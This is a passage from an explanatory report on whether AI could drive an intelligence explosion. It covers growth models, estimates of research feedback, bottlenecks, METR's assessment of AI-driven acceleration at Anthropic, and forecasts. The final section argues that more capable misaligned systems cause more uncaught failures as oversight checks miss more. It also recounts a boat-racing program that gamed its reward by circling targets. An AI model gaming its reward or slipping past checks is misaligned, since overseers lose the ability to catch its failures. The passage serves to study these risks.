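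Doubling the efficiency of AI researchers doubles the size of the workforce. If r is above 1, the extra work produces more than one further doubling, so the loop speeds up. Researchers can estimate r from historical data without knowing λ or β. When efficiency and research input have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

### A worked example

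In this model, each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the previous one. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months. The values of λ and β are only illustrative.

| λ | β | p | r | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 21 months | 121 months |

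Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024. They take about three years or about ten, depending on which of two fairly similar values of p is used, and the difference keeps growing after that. With p at 1.2, the next ten doublings would take less than nine months, and the equation gives an infinite value after about 46 months.

The loop's starting speed also matters. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months, so a first doubling of six months is close to the recent pace. But replacing human researchers with many more AI systems might speed up research immediately. Davidson and Houlden treat this initial speed-up as a separate parameter. If it cut the first doubling to one month, ten doublings would take about 20 months even with p at 0.8, so a loop that is slowing down could still compress several years of progress into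 a much shorter time.

### Estimates of r

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate of r with published ones, including estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) and one from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024).

| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
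| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Efficiency gains in several domains | none given | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. In Tadepalli's calculation, AI efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research staff by about 2.4, so each doubling of research input brought slightly more than one doubling of efficiency. A modest error in either number could move r below 1.

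The six entries in the table are also not independent evidence. Davidson and Houlden say their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same earlier estimates. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, and argues that work so far has used flawed data and models. The estimates show that a software intelligence explosion is possible, but not that it is likely.

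They also describe a loop in which AI does all the research, whereas today people and AI do it together. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the present loop. They calculate that each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared. They think this figure has been increasing, and do not rule out that it will pass 15% soon.

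### Fast growth without an asymptote

When p is above 1, the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects a literal infinity. The equation might still describe a long period of growth before some limit slows it, as an exponential equation describes the growth of bacteria until they run out of food.

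Even mathematically, growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. For example, if a quantity goes from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million in successive years, its percentage growth rate keeps increasing, but its value is finite on every date. AI would grow in this way if Ȧ were proportional to A × log(A). Ord suggests this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the total grows, because it can use the others' findings. The formula holds if that benefit rises with the logarithm of the total. He regards this as a narrow possibility in the standard model, which treats improvement as continuous.

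However, AI improves in rounds rather than continuously, because a company has to design, train and test each system before it can help build the next one. Generation time is the length of one round. If it never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so there can be no asymptote, however large the improvements become. An asymptote requires generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

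Ord uses an example that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI researchers running on the faster chips then need only one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after, and so on. The total time would never exceed four years, however many doublings there were. But if the rounds took one year, then half a year, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, the total would grow without limit, so there would be no asymptote even though each round was shorter than the last.

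The size of each improvement hardly matters to this result. Even enormous improvements can't produce an asymptote unless generation time falls fast enough. If it does, even small and shrinking improvements can produce one, as long as they add up without limit. Generation time therefore can't be replaced by the time efficiency takes to double. A loop that doubles efficiency every month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two months, but the second has fewer chances to build on its own results.

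Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that progress would instead accelerate while AI took over the research and shortened the generation time, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. The limit might come from the hardware, the training data or the design of the first system, so an explosion could end well below the highest physically possible intelligence, and perhaps even short of superintelligence.

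Such a process can be fast without an asymptote. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, each year would bring a decade of progress. This would be an intelligence explosion in the sense used here, although the growth curve would keep the same basic shape. Growth figures from a limited period also cannot show whether an asymptote lies ahead. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would never produce one if the pattern continued, although it looks like the start of one.

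### Burtsev's reproduction number

An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R = χ × a / σ

Here, *a* is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives review, testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could raise productivity by 10%, but half of that benefit is lost because human reviewers cannot check the results in time. If the gain also makes further progress 4% harder, R is 0.5 × 10 / 4, or 1.25. Since R is above 1, the gain leads to a larger one in the next round.

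In the simplest version of the model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing R, so progress can be very fast even when R is below 1. R can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Burtsev's results agree with Ord's that delay is important. However much effort a company puts into research, the effect of an improvement cannot grow by more than a factor of R in each development cycle. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can double at most every six months.

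Burtsev illustrates the model with scenarios that differ only in the strength of feedback, a. The dates are not forecasts.

| Scenario | a | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
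| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Stronger feedback shortens the time to AGI, but it shortens the time from AGI to superintelligence far more, because the gains compound. In the smooth scaling scenario, R stays below 1 throughout, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback.

These numbers depend heavily on Burtsev's assumptions. He has AGI arriving in 2050 without feedback, in line with expert surveys. He also places AGI halfway to the limit of current methods and superintelligence four fifths of the way, with progress slowing sharply near the limit. The 72-year gap follows from those choices. The two fastest scenarios assume that R is already above 1 today, at 1.5 and 3.75, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

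The model can also describe several laboratories that learn from one another. Each may have an R below 1 while their combined R is above 1, because an improvement at one laboratory helps the others and some of the benefit comes back to it. Measuring each laboratory separately could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry. In Burtsev's examples, an open research community goes from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while closed laboratories take 6.1, even though he assumes that the open community puts 20% less effort into research.

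### Harder ideas

Growth in many fields has required more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. AI developers have used up some easy gains too. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicate text from training data and better balancing model size against the amount of data.

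The philosopher David Thorstad makes this one of his objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human level rests on implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has given enough reason to accept them. Chalmers's argument is vulnerable to this objection because it depends on his proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing AI. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, a more intelligent designer may still make a smaller improvement.

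The growth model already accounts for this through β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Harder ideas prevent acceleration only if the difficulty grows faster than the research workforce can make up for it. Chip density doubled roughly 20 times over those four decades, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times, which gives an r of around 5, far above the threshold. There was no explosion because denser chips did not produce a proportionate number of chip designers. AI that could do research would produce more researchers, so falling productivity per researcher does not by itself rule out an explosion.

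But estimates of r come from past data, and β may not stay constant over ten more doublings. Burtsev's model assumes that difficulty rises without limit as a research approach nears its ceiling, so R eventually falls below 1 unless someone finds a new approach. Genewein and colleagues, citing Thorstad, call sustained hyperbolic growth (the kind that leads to an asymptote) a strong assumption. This objection is stronger against prolonged acceleration than against a short burst, which might be enough to get from human level to superintelligence.

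### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models, and most of the rest for experiments. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, many researchers might be unable to run their experiments.

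*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) replaces labour in the growth equation with a mixture of cognitive work and physical inputs such as equipment, where γ is the weight of cognitive work. If the physical inputs stay fixed, p becomes 1 + γλ − β. The paper suggests a γ of about 0.7, because labour accounts for around 70% of research spending in the economy as a whole. In the worked example, this would reduce p from 1.2 to 1.02, and ten doublings would take 56 months instead of 35.

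AI laboratories probably spend a smaller share of their budgets on labour than other research organisations do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. With a γ of one third, p would be only 0.8, and ten doublings would take about ten years. The comparison is rough, because the cost of training a model is not a company's whole research budget. But it shows that a loop that accelerates when researchers are the only input could slow down once experiments count too.

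These calculations also assume that extra thinking can partly make up for a shortage of chips, for instance through better choices about which experiments to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far it can. Their baseline model suggests that researchers and computing power are good substitutes for each other, in which case a shortage of chips might not prevent an explosion. A second model, which accounts for the growing computing power needed for experiments on the most advanced systems, suggests instead that researchers and chips are useful only in roughly fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. More AI researchers would then achieve little without more chips. Whitfill and Wu could not settle which model is right because they had limited data on wages and computing power. The answer depends largely on whether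 researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

Eth and Davidson reply that the computing power an experiment needs can fall. Better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so a company could run more tests on the same chips as its software improved. They also identify possible ways around the months it takes to train a new system from scratch. Their reply is convincing if researchers can keep testing ideas on systems of a fixed size, but weaker if each advance requires tests on larger systems, which could use up the computing power saved.

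### Tasks that resist automation

The standard model also assumes that many weak researchers can substitute for one excellent one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does, which is implausible.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck because they still have to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

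The tasks that AI can't do limit research less if other tasks can partly substitute for them. Suppose AI does 90% of research tasks with unlimited efficiency, and all the human researchers move to the other 10%. If every task is needed in a fixed amount, research can become at most 10 times as productive. If tasks can partly replace one another, as in Tadepalli's main calculation, the maximum is about 370 times. Both limits are finite, so the acceleration can last only if the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking.

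Tadepalli estimates how fast that share is shrinking from METR's measurements of the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete. If research work divides into short and long tasks as he assumes, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work each time that length doubles. Capability then improves more than three times as fast as the threshold requires. Efficiency, with an r of 1.07, barely reaches its own threshold and is the tighter constraint in 80% of his simulations.

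Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. It depends most on how fast efficiency improves. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement, while one occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. His model also omits bottlenecks in computing power for training and experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held.

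METR's tasks may not represent AI research as a whole, either. A system could complete long programming tasks and still be poor at deciding which questions are worth studying. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of research than with others, which could produce a burst of growth that soon ends. If two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI makes one a thousand times as efficient but cannot improve the other, training becomes only about twice as efficient overall. Some parts also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double that. The loop would speed up again only if AI learned to improve the parts that were limiting it.

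### Efficiency and intelligence

The basic model leaves out gains in the intelligence of AI researchers, which is a more important omission than any of these bottlenecks. A measures efficiency, so ten doublings let a company run 1,024 times as many AI researchers on the same chips, or the same number at lower cost, without necessarily making any of them more intelligent. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion", and notes that there is still no proper model of an actual intelligence explosion.

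He suggests that the model may give a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would probably combine the two kinds of improvement. This is reasonable as long as the model is right about efficiency. If experiments or missing skills slow the loop down, the real outcome could fall below that bound.

Intelligence would be hard to measure directly, because even the choice of scale is arbitrary. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, and the same programs have improved exponentially on the underlying scale, which measures a player's odds of winning. Their record could therefore be described as either steady progress or explosive growth.

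An explosion in efficiency could still lead to superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, through vast numbers of human-level systems working together, but only if those systems were good at almost everything and not just AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that most other work requires. AI can get plenty of practice at improving algorithms because a computer can check the results, but more efficient software does not supply training data for work that is harder to check. The loop could therefore run for some time and produce AI that is far better than people at designing algorithms but not at most other things.

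## How far AI already speeds up AI research

The growth models describe what could happen once AI does most AI research. Until late 2026, nearly all the evidence on how much AI was already speeding up that research came from the AI companies themselves. Then METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase probably came from using AI.

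### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Four researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic gave them data on pretraining and on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. They also interviewed staff and saw how much computing power each stage used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and the company's forecasts for a future model.

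METR explains that a large acceleration would have been surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in computing power, so other inputs would have had to grow remarkably to compensate. After seeing the data, most METR staff on the project concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and they still disagreed about the evidence.

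Much of the published case that AI is speeding up AI research comes from benchmark scores. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its models' scores on this index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.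 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue this.

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about the trend in the scores, not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing, which may be why METR's overall range is wider. The index favours tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may have accelerated less, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. But METR could also be underestimating the acceleration, because it saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the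 index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more computing power each year, but that was also true before October 2025. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it considers this number very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says that a burst of hiring, a supply of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of them explains why it has lasted so long.

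Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) offers another explanation for faster progress across the industry. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new method can therefore speed up progress even if AI does none of the research. But the first reasoning models came out in 2024, during METR's comparison period, so their arrival alone does not explain a further acceleration after October 2025. Continued improvements in how developers train them might explain some of it.

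Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous work. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more. The simplest growth models assume that AI does all the research, but at Anthropic people still run it, so the time they need to choose problems and check results can limit its speed.

METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and so concludes that there is a substantial risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it is still not confident in that view. A shortage of chips for experiments could also prevent acceleration while allowing progress to continue, so METR's finding does not settle the dispute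 about whether researchers and computing power can substitute for each other.

Doubling the rate of progress is also far from an intelligence explosion, and one doubling doesn't show whether the exponent in the growth model is above its threshold of 1. The rate could stay at the new level or keep rising. The best test would be a series of comparable measurements over the next few model generations.

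### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

Readers can therefore see that the benchmark trend became steeper, but they can't check most of the reasoning behind the claim that AI caused 80% of the change. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. These parts of the report matter most for predicting how fast research will go. Better AI should accelerate research further if AI caused the acceleration and there are no bottlenecks, but the pace could fall back if the cause was temporary. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible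 interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would damage Anthropic commercially and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason has some merit, because a published method for speeding up AI research would also speed up whatever risks come with it. But it also suits a company that wants to protect its lead, and outsiders can't tell which details would have helped a competitor.

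Critics quoted in Mother Jones question whether METR can check Anthropic when it relies on the company's cooperation. METR takes donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free access to their models, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A sceptic of the intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and takes the risk very seriously, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

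A separate arrangement gives METR more freedom to publish. On 15 October, three weeks before the report came out, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to its own risk assessors' access. The METR employees can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions, such as customer data and some details of model design, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

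### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic said in its public Risk Report in August 2026 that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one.

METR also read a private version of that report, which was less certain. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have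 been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already, and it judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The threshold is meant to give early warning, and a model can cross it without being able to cause a catastrophe.

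In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling caused by AI. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that reports the model's test results, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz. METR's estimate six weeks later differs partly because it used results from newer models and measured something broader. Its main estimate covers acceleration from every cause, whereas the threshold concerns only the part caused by AI. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level.

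They also use different baselines. METR compares Anthropic's progress with its past progress, while the August report compares it with what the company would have achieved without AI. If the easy discoveries are running out, research without AI would have slowed down. AI could then have doubled the pace relative to that slower research even if progress were less than twice as fast as in 2025. The August report's comparison is harder to make because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI.

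On 2 November, three days before METR's report came out, Anthropic told investors that none of its current models had crossed the threshold, though its internal projections suggested that one might soon. It also admitted that it had failed to foresee significant accelerations in the past and might fail again, according to a Romanian news report, *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*. Cotra, having read METR's report and Anthropic's policy, thinks the company has already crossed it. The evidence can't settle which of them is right, because the central estimate is so close to two and the range runs from 1.3 to 3.

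McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands in relation to its policy.

### What the other measures show

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research AI does, using an R&D Automation Index that rates tasks from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. AI had at least a collaborative role in more than 90% of the work but had not reached full autonomy in any area.

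The share of work that AI leads does not translate directly into speed. Suppose the 26% accounts for 26% of research time. If AI finished that work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require large gains on the remaining work too, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about AI assistance. The index is most useful for showing how quickly AI's role is changing. Anthropic warns that developers have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's own work is risky.

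NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Flags Risks Of Humans Losing Control Over AI Systems* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, and that the company's engineers were producing about eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2024. But coding is only part of research, and producing more code doesn't always mean producing better code.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated from the eightfold increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. To see why conciseness matters, suppose research depends equally on code and on everything else, so that output grows with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times the code would then multiply output by about 2.8. But if AI uses twice as many lines to do the same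 job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output only doubles. The company's speed of progress also depends on computing power and on how well researchers' work combines, so even a correct figure for their output would not be enough to determine it.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

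Earlier surveys raised similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question Anthropic had put to its staff and how long they had spent answering it. In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial doesn't show how useful they are now, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

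A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes without help half the time. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its latest systems could work independently on projects of 12 to 16 hours, up from about 90 minutes a year before, and that the length was doubling roughly every four months. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so further progress may be hard to measure until it has longer ones. People also still have to check which tasks the model got right, since it fails half of those at its time horizon.

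OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. OpenAI's claim is about which tasks AI can do, so it does not conflict with METR's finding that AI mostly assists. It also does not include an estimate of how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

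In late November, OpenAI published figures showing how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If other companies published these figures too, outsiders could compare companies without relying on surveys. The figures would miss improvements from reinforcement learning, though, and better text prediction may not bring a matching gain in useful ability.

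### Counter-evidence

AI is much less capable of conducting open-ended research without help. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same. Two cases can't establish how often AI fails at such work, but they show that a system can do the engineering without producing research that experts accept.

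METR's report is consistent with this result, because Anthropic can double its pace while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. McCandlish reads the report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But the report does undercut the inference from this result that AI does little to speed up research. Newer models might also do better than those Kirgis and colleagues tested.

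The writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat. METR has not refuted that observation, because it studied only Anthropic and relied heavily on benchmarks with checkable answers. But the flat results are no longer good evidence that AI isn't speeding up research anywhere. They may mean that AI improves more slowly at real research than on benchmarks, which is one of METR's reasons for caution.

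METR's doubling is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself, because AI can make research much faster even if each gain leads to a smaller one in the next round. METR's report adds evidence that the speed-up is already large, but it doesn't include enough information to calculate the loop's strength. If the growth rates that METR saw rising keep rising, the loop is more likely to become self-sustaining.

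METR's findings do count against forecasts of a very small effect. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's low-end figure of 1.3 is at the top of that range.

### Forecasts and definitions

Several forecasters have become more alarmed since METR's report. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Cotra wrote that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". But according to *Mother Jones*, even the people most worried about AI more commonly think the extreme risks are a few years away.

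The table compares Kokotajlo's forecast with those of Benjamin Todd, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI. It also includes figures from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | November 2026 |
| Todd | Claude leads research at Anthropic | Mid-2027 | November 2026 |
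| Todd | Research at Anthropic almost fully automated | Plausibly by the end of 2027 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher (the company's target) | March 2028 | September 2026 |
| Clark | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | May 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 |
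| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

These forecasts, whose dates span more than twenty years, are of different events. Todd's forecast for mid-2027 is about AI doing most of the work on research tasks while people supervise. Clark's is about AI building a successor with no people involved. The experts' forecast is about AI excelling at every mainly non-physical occupation, including many where nobody can easily check the answers. AI research could be fully automated years before AI met that standard. The definition alone can change the date by years. Forecasters on the two Metaculus questions, about 1,800 on one and 1,900 on the other, gave dates four years apart.

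The phrase "recursive self-improvement" causes similar confusion. People who agree on everything METR found can still disagree about whether it has started, because they define it differently. The Indian Express uses the phrase for AI that designs its own successor without human help, which Anthropic has not achieved. This report uses it more broadly to include AI helping to build better AI, which has already begun.

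Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Todd reached his dates by extending the trend in Anthropic's internal data on research automation. Those dates may be too early, because the remaining tasks may be harder than those AI has taken over so far, which would slow the trend before it reaches full automation. The expert survey may err in the other direction. It took place before METR's report, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

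The dates in the table are not forecasts of superintelligence. An automated AI researcher would bring it closer, but how much closer depends on whether faster AI research also improves AI at work that is hard to check. METR's doubling concerns well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence of how soon AI would improve at hard-to-check work.

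## Why a misaligned system can do more harm as it becomes more capable

The fourth premise is that greater capability makes misalignment and misuse more harmful. For misalignment, people often shorten this to "risk scales with capability". The phrase does not distinguish between how often a system misbehaves, how much harm each failure does, and how often people fail to catch a failure in time. These can change in opposite directions, so a new model can misbehave less often than the one it replaces and still cause more harm in total.

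### Fewer failures per task, more failures in total

Suppose an AI system does a million tasks a year. In 1 task out of 10,000 it does something seriously wrong that nobody intended, and the company's checks miss 10% of these failures. Its successor's failure rate is a tenth as high, but customers find it more useful and give it 30 times as many tasks. Its work is also harder to follow, so the checks miss 20% of its failures. The number of missed failures therefore rises from 10 a year to 60.

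| | First system | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 30 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 300 |
| Share missed | 10% | 20% |
| Uncaught failures | 10 | 60 |

The successor fails a tenth as often per task but causes six times as many uncaught failures, 60 instead of 10. Even if the checks still caught the same share of failures, heavier use would have tripled the number to 30. To keep the number at 10 with the weaker checks, the successor would have to fail only once in 600,000 tasks.

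Each customer is still safer, because uncaught failures drop from 10 per million tasks to 2. A company can therefore truthfully call its new model safer while the total number of failures rises. The table also leaves out how bad each failure is. If the successor controlled more important things and each uncaught failure did ten times as much damage, the total harm would be 60 times as great.

### Where unintended goals come from

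Developers train a model by rewarding some results over others, rather than writing goals into it directly, and the reward may be flawed. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for its score. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

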